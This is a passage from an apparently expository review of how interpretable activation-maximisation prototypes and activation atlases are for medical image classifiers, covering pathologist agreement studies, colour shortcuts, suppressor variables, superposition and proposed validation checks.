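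On the nine tissues, kappa was 0.75 for real patches and 0.31 for prototypes. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, would be 1/9, and two pathologists would have agreed on about 78% of the real patches and 39% of the prototypes.

Kappa doesn't measure whether labels are correct, since four pathologists who make the same mistake agree perfectly. But low agreement limits how accurate they can be. If two pathologists each label 70% of the prototypes correctly, they must both be correct, and therefore agree, on at least 40%. Agreement of 39% means their average accuracy was below 70%. Gustav and colleagues call it moderate to high.

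The reported specificity (the share of images from other classes that a pathologist correctly keeps out of a given class) is also high, but random guessing among nine labels would already give 89%.

### Which prototypes the pathologists recognised

Fat, lymphocytes, tumour epithelium and normal bowel lining stayed the most recognisable. The fat prototypes had large empty bubbles with thin walls, and the lymphocyte prototypes were packed with small dark nuclei. In the tumour prototypes, crowded cells of uneven shape formed irregular glands. Pathologists look for these features in real tissue. No study of X-rays or brain scans has shown a comparable result using several independent readers.

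The pathologists often confused stroma with smooth muscle. Both stain pink and contain long, thin cells, so some confusion is understandable.

The pathologists did much worse with the cancers. Prototypes for adenocarcinomas, cancers that form glands, looked alike whether the cancer came from the colon, lung or prostate. When Gustav and colleagues merged the adenocarcinomas into one class, the pathologists labelled that class and melanoma more consistently than the rest, but they still took some adenocarcinoma prototypes for lymphoma, sarcoma or kidney cancer. There was hardly any consensus when all eleven cancers were kept separate.

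Some of these mistakes are hard to explain by resemblance between the diseases. For example, the pathologists labelled lymphoma prototypes as sarcoma and breast cancer prototypes as kidney cancer. Yet the paper's captions describe diffuse sheets of large lymphoid cells in the lymphoma prototypes and bundles of spindle-shaped cells in the sarcoma prototypes. A disease's features are evidently much easier to find in a prototype when the caption names the disease.

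### How an activation atlas works

A class prototype shows only one extreme of what a network has learned. An activation atlas is a map of many pictures that covers the patterns a layer typically produces. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, using a network trained on photographs. Gustav and colleagues adapted the procedure to UNI:

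1. Run many real patches through the network and record one layer's activations for each. Each patch gives a long list of numbers.
2. Use a program called t-SNE to place the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists that fall in each cell.
4. For each cell, optimise an image until its activations are as close as possible to that average. This is called feature inversion.
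5. Put each image in its cell.

Step 4 is close to activation maximisation, except that the program aims for activations typical of real patches instead of the highest possible value.

The program can also label each cell with the class its activations most support. Suppose a cell's average activations are 2 and 1, and the slopes of the tumour logit with respect to them are 0.5 and −0.3. The cell's contribution to the tumour logit is roughly 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. The program does the same for the other classes and picks the one with the largest contribution. In practice, it computes the contributions for each image first and then averages them.

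An atlas can expose a network's faults. Carter and colleagues noticed that one pattern supporting "great white shark" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, probably because the network used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each and got the intended wrong classification about two times in five.

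However, the map can show only patterns that occur in the sampled images, and different t-SNE settings can rearrange it. Averaging can also make its pictures ambiguous. For example, if stroma patches give the activations (10, 0) and muscle patches give (0, 10), a grid cell with equal numbers of both has an average of (5, 5), which no real patch produced. Its picture might look like a mixture even though the network separates the two tissues perfectly.

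### What the pathologists saw in the atlases

For the nine tissues, the pathologists' kappa on the atlas images was 0.58, between the 0.31 for prototypes and the 0.75 for real patches. This figure may be slightly inflated, because Gustav and colleagues had inspected atlases from all 24 layers and chosen layer 14 as a compromise between clear separation and excessive detail. Accuracy can't be reported alongside kappa, because each atlas image comes from an average over many patches and so has no correct answer.

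The abstract reports a kappa of 0.82 for coarse cancer groups and 0.11 for cancer subtypes. The two values come from different sets of cancers, so the drop between them overstates the effect of using finer labels.

| Cancers in the set | Classifier's accuracy | Kappa, adenocarcinomas merged | Kappa, all cancers separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 86% | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Splitting the adenocarcinomas lowered kappa by 0.23 in the smaller set and by 0.26 in the larger one. Going from five cancers to eleven lowered it by more than 0.4 in both columns. If the pathologists used the eleven labels equally often, a kappa of 0.11 would mean that two of them agreed on about 19% of the images, compared with 9% if they had guessed.

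Results on a third set, of eight cancers, suggest that the number of labels is not the main problem. Merging its adenocarcinomas left four labels, the same number as in the five-cancer set, but kappa was only 0.30. The five-cancer set contrasts adenocarcinoma with lymphoma, sarcoma and melanoma, which are very different diseases. In the eight-cancer set, the alternatives to adenocarcinoma are two kidney cancers and a lung cancer, which also arise from epithelium.

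### Could software replace the pathologists?

Pathologists' time is expensive, so Gustav and colleagues also tested several automatic ways of labelling the atlas images. The most successful used the network's own class contributions, as in the tumour example. For the tissues and the coarser cancer groups, these labels matched the pathologists' about as well as the pathologists matched one another. Agreement among the pathologists was modest, at about 63% (kappa 0.58). Because the labels come from the network under study, they cannot serve as an independent check on it.

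Other methods compared each atlas image with real patches. LPIPS measures how differently two images activate a neural network, and DreamSim is a similar measure tuned to people's judgements of similarity. Both worked better when they used the most similar individual examples rather than distances to whole classes. On the tissues, DreamSim agreed with pathologists more than LPIPS did, but its agreement varied more from one pathologist to another. LPIPS improved in some comparisons when it used Prov-GigaPath, a network trained on pathology slides. Both measures were designed for photographs and may miss small differences between cells.

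Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from a class's average relative to the class's spread, failed almost completely. It assigned most atlas images to only a few classes. Gustav and colleagues suspect it failed because it assumes a simple bell-shaped spread that tissue classes don't have.

### Is the pathology to blame?

Gustav and colleagues observe that the atlases became harder to label for classes where pathologists also disagreed about real images. They infer that the ambiguity reflects the complexity of the pathology "rather than visualization artifacts".

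The observation is sound, and the contrast between the two sets with four labels supports it, but poor pictures would produce the same pattern. Through frosted glass, most people could still tell a cat from a bus but might mistake a cat for a fox. The animals' resemblance makes that pair harder to tell apart, but people would make the mistake only because the glass obscures their view.

The drop from 0.75 to 0.31 is the clearest sign of such a problem. The tissue classes and the pathologists were the same, so the complexity of the tissue alone cannot explain the drop. The classifier had learned the classes well enough to be right 92% of the time. The atlas images came from the same frozen encoder and reached 0.58. This suggests that how the images are made matters, although the atlas used a different layer and its images may not cover the nine tissues evenly.

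Confusion between stroma and muscle accounts for little of the drop. If the pathologists had agreed on 78% of prototypes for the other seven tissues, as on real patches, and had guessed between stroma and muscle for those two, they would still have agreed on about 72% of all prototypes, for a kappa of 0.68. Even with no agreement on stroma and muscle, kappa would have been 0.56.

Agreement must have fallen for the recognisable tissues too. If it had stayed at 78% for fat, lymphocytes, tumour and normal lining, it would have had to fall below 10% for the other five classes, which is worse than guessing. These calculations assume equal use of the nine labels, but moderately uneven use would not change the conclusion.

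The cancer results also indicate that UNI's features contain distinctions that pathologists could not see in the atlas images. The classifier was slightly more accurate with eleven cancers than with five, but the pathologists' agreement on the images fell sharply. UNI's features can be readable in another form, since pathologists in the *Histoscope* study judged 82% of sparse-autoencoder feature panels from UNI to show a single thing.

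### Colour as a possible shortcut

Another possible cause is the dataset. In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) trained a simple classifier using only each patch's average red, green and blue values. It classified the tissue correctly in 53.8% of test patches, compared with 11% by guessing. A version that used the full colour distribution, but no shape information, reached 82.2%.

Some of this is real biology, because clusters of lymphocytes are full of purple nuclei. But Ignatov and Malivenko found processing faults that differed between classes. Many fat and background patches were heavily JPEG-compressed, which leaves a visible grid, and most background patches were so corrupted that they had no biological meaning left. Gustav and colleagues describe their background prototypes as pale areas with little structure and link them partly to processing artefacts, so the prototypes may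 reflect these faults.

Correcting the colours does not remove the problem. *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* (Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for standardising stains on a sample of 13,500 patches, and all of them left some colour differences between tissues. In *STARC-9* (2025), models trained on NCT-CRC-HE-100K scored below 90% on independent slides from Stanford, as we would expect if they relied partly on that dataset's peculiarities.

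If colour alone can raise a logit, the optimisation has less need to build recognisable cells. The tissues that are easiest to identify by colour should then have the least readable prototypes. The results look more like the opposite:

| Tissue | Identified from colours alone | Pathologists' reading of the prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 94.2% | Recognisable |
| Lymphocytes | 90.2% | Recognisable |
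| Tumour epithelium | 89.5% | Recognisable |
| Normal bowel lining | 60.5% | Recognisable |
| Smooth muscle | 55.2% | Often confused with stroma |
| Stroma | 46.1% | Often confused with muscle |

So colour is probably not the main reason for the drop. It may even have helped the pathologists, who could have recognised some prototypes by their colour instead of their cells. Showing them the same prototypes in greyscale would test this.

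A hidden shortcut is more plausible for the cancers. Rodrigues and colleagues note that TCGA images have similar biases, including signs of which hospital a slide came from. If hospitals contributed different mixes of cancers, a classifier could use those signs to tell the cancers apart. A prototype that faithfully showed a hospital's staining would still look meaningless to a pathologist, who would have no reason to associate that staining with kidney cancer.

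## Why disease prototypes are hard to read

Researchers have suggested at least five causes for why disease prototypes are hard to read, besides ordinary problems such as too little data. They support most of these with arguments rather than experiments. Only one of the five, the mixing of features inside the network, has a dedicated experiment on medical images, and no study has varied one cause while holding the others fixed.

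### One label, several signs

Eitel and colleagues suspect that disease prototypes are hard to read because disease patterns are so varied. A network trained on photographs learns features such as eyes and ears, which are easy to recognise in a prototype. In Alzheimer's disease or brain tumours, the patterns that distinguish patients differ substantially from one patient to the next, even though all patients with the same disease share a label.

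An invented pneumonia classifier shows what this can do to a prototype. It measures the strength, from 0 upwards, of four features in a chest X-ray:

- A is a cloudy patch in the lung, which is a sign of pneumonia.
- B is fluid at the base of the lung, which is another sign.
- C is a heart monitor's wire, a shortcut feature that works because sicker patients wear one more often.
- D is the spine, which appears in every X-ray.

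The class logit is 2A + 2B + C. The spine has no weight because it doesn't help to tell patients apart. With a penalty of half the squared length, the program maximises

2A + 2B + C − ½(A² + B² + C² + D²)

The slopes are 2 − A, 2 − B, 1 − C and −D. All four are zero at (2, 2, 1, 0), so the prototype contains both signs and the wire but no spine. If patients usually have either the patch or the fluid, perhaps no patient looks like this. The four numbers are easy to interpret, but a reader sees only a picture. The patch, the fluid and the wire may overlap in it, and it has no anatomy to show where they belong.

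Now suppose the network uses whichever sign is stronger, so the logit is max(2A, 2B). If a run starts with A at 0.2 and B at 0.1, only A affects the logit, so A rises to 2 while the penalty shrinks everything else to 0. A run that starts with B ahead ends with B alone. An even mixture, (1, 1, 0, 0), scores only 2 − 1 = 1 on the objective, while either sign alone scores 4 − 2 = 2. Each picture would show one sign clearly and omit the other, so a researcher who stopped after one run would miss a sign.

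Real networks can do both, because their final layer adds up weighted features, while earlier max-pooling layers keep only the strongest response in each window.

Photograph classes are also mixed, but their prototypes are often readable. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni's enlarged prototype for "screw" showed screws from above and from two oblique angles, and the one for "ox" showed close-ups of horns, hair and a head. So a mixture can be readable if its parts lie side by side and the reader recognises each one.

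Eitel and colleagues recovered the shapes of planted lesions, but they kept round and square lesions in separate datasets. Nobody seems to have trained one network on both shapes under a single label, which would directly test whether combining different appearances in one class makes its prototype hard to read.

### Small departures from a shared anatomy

Carloni averaged more than 86,000 chest X-rays pixel by pixel. The patients differed in sex, age and position, but the spine, lungs, collarbones and abdomen were still clearly visible in the average.

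Carloni thinks this regularity helps explain why medical networks can do reasonably well with little data. It also means that the features separating pneumonia from oedema must be subtler and more abstract than those separating an aeroplane from a cat.

A prototype for an enlarged heart might show only the areas where an X-ray of one differs from a normal X-ray. Suppose a chest is 400 pixels wide, a normal heart takes up 180 of them and an enlarged one 220. If both hearts are centred, the two X-rays differ only in a strip 20 pixels wide on each side of the heart. A network could detect the enlargement from those strips, so its prototype might consist of two bright strips and no heart. A reader could make sense of the strips on top of a normal X-ray, but on their own they could be almost anything.

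The planted lesions are the best evidence against this explanation. They were also small changes to images that otherwise looked alike, yet their shapes were clear in the prototypes. But a square can be recognised without its surroundings, while a heart is enlarged only relative to the chest around it. The explanation may therefore hold for signs that depend on their surroundings but not for signs with a distinctive shape.

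Nobody has tested whether prototypes become harder to read as the images in a dataset become more alike. The average X-ray shows that X-rays resemble one another, but not that this resemblance makes their prototypes hard to read. Resemblance also can't explain why prototypes of tissue slides are hard to read, because patches from those slides have no common layout.

Carloni's photograph prototypes, which included a dalmatian, a boxer and a Maltese, were easy to interpret even though dog breeds also share an anatomy. But those networks also had to tell dogs from lemons and castles, so a dog's general appearance helped them classify images. A network trained only to tell dalmatians from boxers could rely on spots.

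### What separates the classes

Training rewards a classifier for telling classes apart, which doesn't require a full picture of any disease. That is why the spine is missing in the four-feature example. The network may also have to find differences that doctors don't normally look for. The eleven cancers in the study by Gustav and colleagues included adenocarcinoma of the colon and adenocarcinoma of the rectum as separate classes. These differ by definition in where they grow, which a small patch of tissue doesn't show. A pathologist may have no name for the features the classifier used to separate them.

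A prototype can even contain features that have no connection with the disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two measurements:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d is a disturbance. In an X-ray, x₁ could be the brightness of the lung, which depends on infection (s) and the exposure setting (d), and x₂ the brightness of the shoulder, which depends only on the exposure setting. Subtracting the shoulder's brightness from the lung's gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the ideal weights are 1 and −1.

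With the penalty from the four-feature example, the prototype is (1, −1), a bright lung with a dark shoulder. The dark shoulder might puzzle a radiologist because it has nothing to do with pneumonia. Sick and healthy patients have equally bright shoulders on average, and the network uses the shoulder only to correct for exposure.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such features suppressor variables. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. They show that many popular explanation methods, including the gradient, assign importance to suppressors. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. They don't discuss activation maximisation, but a linear model's prototype, when computed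 with a squared penalty, is proportional to the same weights, so it has the same problem.

A reader also cannot identify a suppressor from the prototype alone. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights mean something different when the features are independent. In that case, the dark shoulder would itself be evidence of disease.

For linear models there is a correction, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the features vary together. Suppose s and d vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. Then

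[5 4; 4 4] × (1, −1) = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

and the shoulder disappears. A deep network has no single list of weights to correct in this way.

Photograph classifiers also learn only what separates their classes, and may well use suppressors too. Their prototypes might be better because a classifier has to learn more about what a llama looks like to distinguish it from 999 other classes than it has to learn about a disease to distinguish "finding" from "no finding". But the number of classes alone can't determine how good the prototypes are, since the pathologists did worse with prototypes of eleven cancers than with those of nine tissues.

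It is unknown how much suppressors contribute to real medical prototypes. The cancer prototypes would be a good place to look, because the cancer classifier could have benefited from correcting for stain. Gustav and colleagues standardised the stain colours of the tissue patches but not those of the cancer patches.

### Units that mix features

Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies this in very small networks.

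Suppose a layer has two neurons but the network needs three features. It could represent haze as (1, 0), a wire as (0, 1) and a rib edge as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to both haze and rib edges, and a prototype of that neuron contains both. But haze and a wire together, each at a strength of 0.7, also give (0.7, 0.7), the same as a rib edge. The arrangement therefore works well only if haze and wires seldom occur together. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) summarises a result that fits this, which is that the small networks showed more superposition when features occurred more rarely.

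Superposition is different from a label that covers several signs. A pneumonia output should respond to both a cloudy patch and fluid, however many neurons the network has, because both are evidence of pneumonia. Haze and rib edges share a neuron only because the network has more features to represent than neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes a similar distinction between "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature, and "polysemantic" ones, which respond to unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder might separate the haze from the rib edges, but the pneumonia output would still respond to both of its signs.

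Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct medical evidence in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*. They grew neurons from the stem cells of healthy people and people with inherited Parkinson's disease, then photographed them with fluorescent markers for nuclei, mitochondria (which supply energy) and lysosomes (which break down waste). They trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 images to tell healthy neurons from those with any of three mutations, which it did with about 90% accuracy.

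Some of the network's channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes. Park and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 channels, and the resulting features responded to single structures such as the envelope around the nucleus. Activation maximisation on these features produced prototypes that matched recognisable structures, including mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus.

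This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that superposition had made the original channels unreadable. Testing that would require people to rate prototypes of channels and of separated features without knowing which were which. The clustered mitochondria and lysosomes also show that a feature can involve both structures for a biological reason, so a channel that responds to both isn't necessarily in superposition. The autoencoder setting that Park and colleagues chose for interpretation also left about 72% of the variation in the layer's activations unexplained, although its features kept most of what separates the classes, since a classifier using them was still 88% accurate.

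Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition, as both *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explain. If two neurons represent haze as (0.7, 0.7) and a wire as (0.7, −0.7), each neuron helps represent both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. The second paper also cites a finding that some autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well on several evaluations as fully trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

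A larger problem for this explanation is that networks trained on photographs have mixed neurons too. Elhage and colleagues report that these neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, a photograph classifier. Mixing could explain why prototypes are harder to read for scans than for photographs only if medical networks mix more, or if readers find medical mixtures harder to separate. Park and colleagues argue that biological images make superposition worse because cells have far more possible states than a network has neurons, but they did not compare their network with one trained on photographs.

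### What readers already know

In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni first made prototypes of 26 familiar classes, such as bananas and zebras, using three well-known networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The prototypes were easy to recognise and stayed broadly the same even when the penalty on pixel values varied a thousandfold.

Some of them also contained things that weren't part of the object. The prototypes for "hammer", "nail", "screw" and "knot" included fingers and hands, and the one for "plate" included forks, knives and glasses. The llama prototypes contained diamond-shaped wire mesh, probably because many photographs of llamas show them behind fences.

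Anyone can see that the mesh isn't part of the llama. Carloni argues that we use common sense to separate an object from its usual surroundings, and that it fails us in specialised fields. Suppose an X-ray prototype has a fine, net-like texture near the edge of the lung. It could be scarring, the grain of a particular scanner or noise from the optimisation. Most people who build these networks couldn't say which, so they couldn't tell whether the network had learned a sign of disease or a shortcut.

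Doctors have the missing knowledge, but it didn't solve the problem for tissue slides. The four pathologists, one of them board-certified, agreed well on real patches but poorly on prototypes of the same tissues, so ignorance of the tissues can't explain the drop. They may have lacked practice in reading signs outside their normal context, which no medical training provides.

Carloni interpreted the X-ray prototypes without a radiologist, so it is still unclear whether they are hard to read mainly because the reader lacks medical knowledge. One test would be to show the same prototypes to radiologists and engineers. If the radiologists were no better at picking out known signs and shortcuts, something other than a lack of medical knowledge would be the main obstacle.

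### Is it just bad data or bad settings?

All five causes would matter less if better data, training or optimisation made the prototypes readable.

Small datasets are a plausible reason that prototypes from brain scans are hard to read. Eitel and colleagues trained their sex classifier on few scans. They note that a network's filters become smoother as its performance improves, and they expect prototypes to do the same. But Carloni's retrained sex classifier had about 86,500 X-rays and was 96% accurate, and its prototypes were no more readable. More data may be necessary, but it evidently isn't enough. Carloni also points out that many scans are grey and so contain less information than photographs. That may contribute, but the prototypes of planted lesions were readable in grey, and many of the cancer prototypes were unreadable even in colour.

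Poor settings are harder to rule out because no team can try every combination. Gustav and colleagues list their choice of layer and optimisation method among the limitations of their study, and recommend repeating it with different starting images and settings. Carloni's X-ray prototypes may be sensitive to the settings because no single pattern raises the logit much more than the others, so small changes in the settings can determine which one appears.

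Weak image priors are the most serious rival explanation for why disease prototypes are hard to read. Researchers have spent years refining priors for photographs, and the best of these have no good equivalent for scans. The pathologists' better agreement on activation-atlas images also suggests that priors matter. Carloni's X-ray penalties didn't help, but they were flawed.

Image priors and mixed labels are also difficult to separate, as the four-feature example shows. Suppose an image prior includes the fact that the patch and the fluid seldom occur together, and subtracts a further 2AB from the objective. For these two features, the objective is now

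2A + 2B − ½(A² + B²) − 2AB

The best image with equal amounts of both signs has A = B = ⅔ and scores about 1.3. An image with only one sign, at a strength of 2, scores 2. The prototype would therefore show a single sign, as a real patient might, although the network still adds the two signs. If the prior also pulled D towards its normal value instead of 0, the spine would return. The prototype would be much easier to read, but the spine and the separation of the signs would come from the prior.

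### The hummingbird sign

The best test would be a disease with one obvious sign. Eitel and colleagues proposed the hummingbird outline in progressive supranuclear palsy, a disease that causes falls and difficulty moving the eyes. *'Hummingbird' sign in progressive supranuclear palsy* (Shukla, Sinha and colleagues, 2009) describes a 66-year-old man with the disease whose midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, had shrunk while the pons below it was relatively preserved. On an MRI slice through the middle of the head, seen from the side, the two looked like a hummingbird's head and body.

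People can recognise this sign reliably. Anyfantakis, Manouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Progressive Supranuclear Palsy Be Accurately Identified via MRI*, had two researchers examine scans of 30 patients and 72 healthy people without knowing the diagnoses. The two agreed in every case, and found the sign in 90% of the patients and 5.6% of the healthy people.

Anyfantakis and colleagues cite three other studies that found it less often, in 58% to 68% of patients. *Simple biomarkers to distinguish Parkinson’s disease from its mimics in clinical practice* describes a larger study that found it in 55.3% of 85 patients and in fewer than 1% of people with Parkinson's disease, people with multiple system atrophy (a related disease) and healthy people. The review adds that such signs are less dependable early in the disease.

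Even this label covers several patterns. Many patients have no hummingbird, and Anyfantakis and colleagues found other frequent signs, such as enlarged fluid-filled spaces near the brainstem. As in the four-feature example, a prototype might show the hummingbird and the enlarged spaces together. That should still be much easier to read than a mixture of faint textures.

Nobody appears to have published a synthesised prototype of the disease. Researchers have trained classifiers for it but explain them in other ways. In *MRI classification of progressive supranuclear palsy, Parkinson disease and controls*, Volkmann, Höglinger and colleagues used a network that distinguished patients from healthy people with 95% accuracy, based on measurements of chosen brain regions. The midbrain was among the important regions, but maximising an output of this network would produce a list of measurements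 rather than an image.

Li, Kristjánsdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid CNN and ML Framework for Multi-modal Classification of Movement Disorders*, come closer. Their 3D network takes MRI scans and masks outlining 12 brain structures. To see how it distinguishes the palsy from Parkinson's disease, they averaged heat maps over the test patients. In the brainstem, the average peaked in the part of the midbrain whose shrinkage produces the hummingbird. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the network has separate inputs for the brainstem, the fluid-filled ventricles and the striatum, all of which the disease affects, so the heat maps could hardly highlight anything irrelevant. The heat maps also show only where the network responded, not whether it had learned the bird's outline.

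An easy way to run the test may be to make a prototype from a version of their network that received only the masks. That version separated the two diseases better than one that received only the MRI scans, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.94 and 0.88 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The prototype would be a set of outlines with no grey texture to interpret, so a neurologist could see at once whether the midbrain was too thin for the pons.

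A network trained on single slices through the middle of the head would be even simpler. Li and colleagues mention one by Kiryu and colleagues that distinguished the palsy, Parkinson's disease and multiple system atrophy with more than 90% accuracy. Whoever makes the prototypes should avoid warping the scans closely to a standard template, as Eitel and colleagues did, because that could stretch the shrunken midbrain back towards its normal shape.

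The result would be informative if covering the midbrain in real scans first showed that the network relied on it. A visible hummingbird would then mean that existing methods can recover a real sign of disease, and that unreadable prototypes in other cases are more likely due to varied or subtle signs. If the hummingbird prototype were unreadable too, the most likely cause would be the method used to make it.

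## Checking a prototype before relying on it

A prototype can be easy to read and still mislead. An apparent sign of disease may come from the starting noise or the regulariser, or the network may respond to it in the synthesised image but hardly use it on patients' scans. The six checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Researchers developed most of them on photograph classifiers, and none of the medical studies described so far ran all six.

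### Repeat the run with other seeds and settings

The first check is to feed the finished prototype back into the network and read the scores for every class. Görgün and colleagues did this with a MACO prototype of a Maltese dog. ResNet50 gave it 41% for "silky terrier", a similar breed, and 20% for "coral reef". High scores for similar classes are common, but a high score for an unrelated class suggests that the optimisation has added something irrelevant.

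The next check is to repeat the optimisation about ten times from different random noise, and again with a weaker and a stronger penalty. A structure in the prototype passes if it returns in most of the runs, even if its position changes. If it appears in only one or two runs, it may be noise or one of several patterns that excite the unit. More runs should show whether it recurs.

Another check is to maximise other classes with the same settings. If the prototypes for "enlarged heart" and "no finding" contain the same structure, the settings probably produced it, or all the classes share it.

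A structure that passes the check may still be only part of what the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues partly address this by grouping similar training images and starting a run from the average of each group. For pneumonia, one group might contain X-rays with a cloudy patch and another X-rays with fluid.

### Plant a known sign

The next check is whether the method can recover a sign that the network is known to have learned. Eitel and colleagues did this with artificial brain lesions. For a chest X-ray classifier, a researcher could copy the training data, draw a small ring on a tenth of the pneumonia images, and train a second network on the copy. Adding the ring to healthy X-rays should then raise the second network's pneumonia logit. If it doesn't, the network hasn't learned the ring and can't be used to test the method.

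The method passes if people who have never seen the ring can spot it in the prototype. If they can't, the method can miss a feature the network relies on, so not seeing a shortcut in other prototypes is very weak evidence that the network doesn't use one.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a large version of this test on photographs. They planted 12 features in a ResNet50, so that it classified 96% of images with a smiley emoji as "bullfrog" and 31% of images with a fork as "cicada". They tested seven existing ways of synthesising images, four of which were versions of activation maximisation. The best was one of the other three, which uses an image generator to design patches that change the network's classification.

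*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which grew out of this work, gives the score to beat as 49%, the rate at which people shown synthesised images picked the right feature from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%. Planted features also tend to be easier to identify than natural ones because networks learn them unusually strongly, so a method that recovers a bold planted ring could still miss faint scarring.

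Sometimes the right answer is already known, and nothing needs to be planted. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity from images, and maximised the predicted activity of visual areas whose preferences neuroscientists had already mapped. The patterns became larger and more complex from the first area to the fourth, as expected. The image for an area that responds to faces showed the right kind of feature but exaggerated it, driving the area's predicted activity about four times as high as a photograph of a face did.

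### Compare it with the real images that excite the unit most

To check a prototype, researchers can run the network on scans it was not trained on, sort them by the unit's activation, and compare the top scans with the prototype. The prototype passes if its main structure is common in the top scans and much rarer in a random sample. If the structure is missing from the top scans, it probably contributes little to the unit's response to patient scans.

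A prototype's activation is also worth comparing with those of real images. If a prototype excites a unit much less than real images do, it does not show what the unit responds to best. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared prototypes with the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. A prototype made with the older Fourier method produced a higher activation than one of these photographs only about 31% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL, the researchers' own method.

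The case for including real images goes back to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), in which real photographs were meant as a simple baseline. Participants saw images that excited a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and others that excited it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time when the examples were prototypes and 92% when they were real photographs. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72% against 91%.

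When people saw only one example instead of several, the scores fell to about 65% for a prototype and 73% for a photograph. This matters because papers often print a single prototype per class.

One objection is that real examples have an unfair advantage when the questions also use real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network behaves on real images. That is certainly true in a hospital.

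*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the comparison with nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Real photographs were more helpful than prototypes for every network, and newer, more accurate networks were no easier to understand than one from 2014. Prototypes were more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, but still less helpful than photographs.

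Zhou and colleagues point out that a small change in the activation cut-off can replace many of the real images selected. A researcher should therefore look at scans from further down the list as well as the top nine.

### Check whether the network processes it like a real image

Two images can get the same pneumonia score for different reasons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proposed a test for this that compares activations layer by layer. They measured how similarly a layer responds to two images using rank correlation, which is 1 if both images put the neurons in the same order from least to most active. They then rescaled the result:

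score = (r_prototype − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_prototype is the average correlation between a prototype and real images of its class, r_same is the average correlation between real images of the same class, and r_different is the average between real images of different classes. If these are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.20, the score is 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13. A score near 1 is a pass, and a score near 0 means the prototype resembles its own class no more than images from other classes do.

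For class prototypes from InceptionV1, the score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the network's response to a cat prototype was about as similar to its response to real cats as its response to an image of a pizza would be. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such prototypes do not explain how the network processes natural images. They add that passing this check would not prove a prototype trustworthy.

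The score is harder to interpret for chest X-rays because they all look alike. For example, r_same might be 0.82 and r_different 0.80. Dividing by a difference of 0.02 would magnify any random error, so it is safer to report the raw correlations as well. A prototype that shows only a sign of disease, without ribs or a heart, would also fail in many layers even if the sign were genuine. Comparing only the channels that contribute most to the pneumonia logit would reduce this problem.

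More recent work supports the concern that a network can reach the same output by different routes. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images, optimised by changing a few parts of a white canvas, that a network represents much like a real target image. When the researchers gradually blended one of these with the real image, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering. The same blending is easy to try with a prototype and a real X-ray, and a deep dip in the logit halfway would suggest that the two images excite the unit in different ways.

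Newer prototypes may do better on the layer test partly because they are designed to. VITAL, for example, matches its prototypes' activations to those of real images, so a good score is weaker evidence for a VITAL prototype than for an ordinary one. A good score also doesn't guarantee a readable picture. Görgün and colleagues found that the activations of DeepInversion's dog prototypes in the network's second-to-last layer fell among those of real dogs of the right breed, although people could hardly recognise a dog in the prototypes.

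Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more basic limit, that even a perfectly optimised prototype may not show how a unit responds to other images. Suppose a unit's activation depends on haze (A) and a tube (B), each measured from 0 to 1. The activation is 0.9A + 0.1B in one network and 0.1A + 0.9B in another. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when haze and tube are at full strength, and their minimum of 0 when both are absent, so a perfect optimiser would produce the same prototype for both. Yet an X-ray with full-strength haze and no tube gives 0.9 in the first network and 0.1 in the second.

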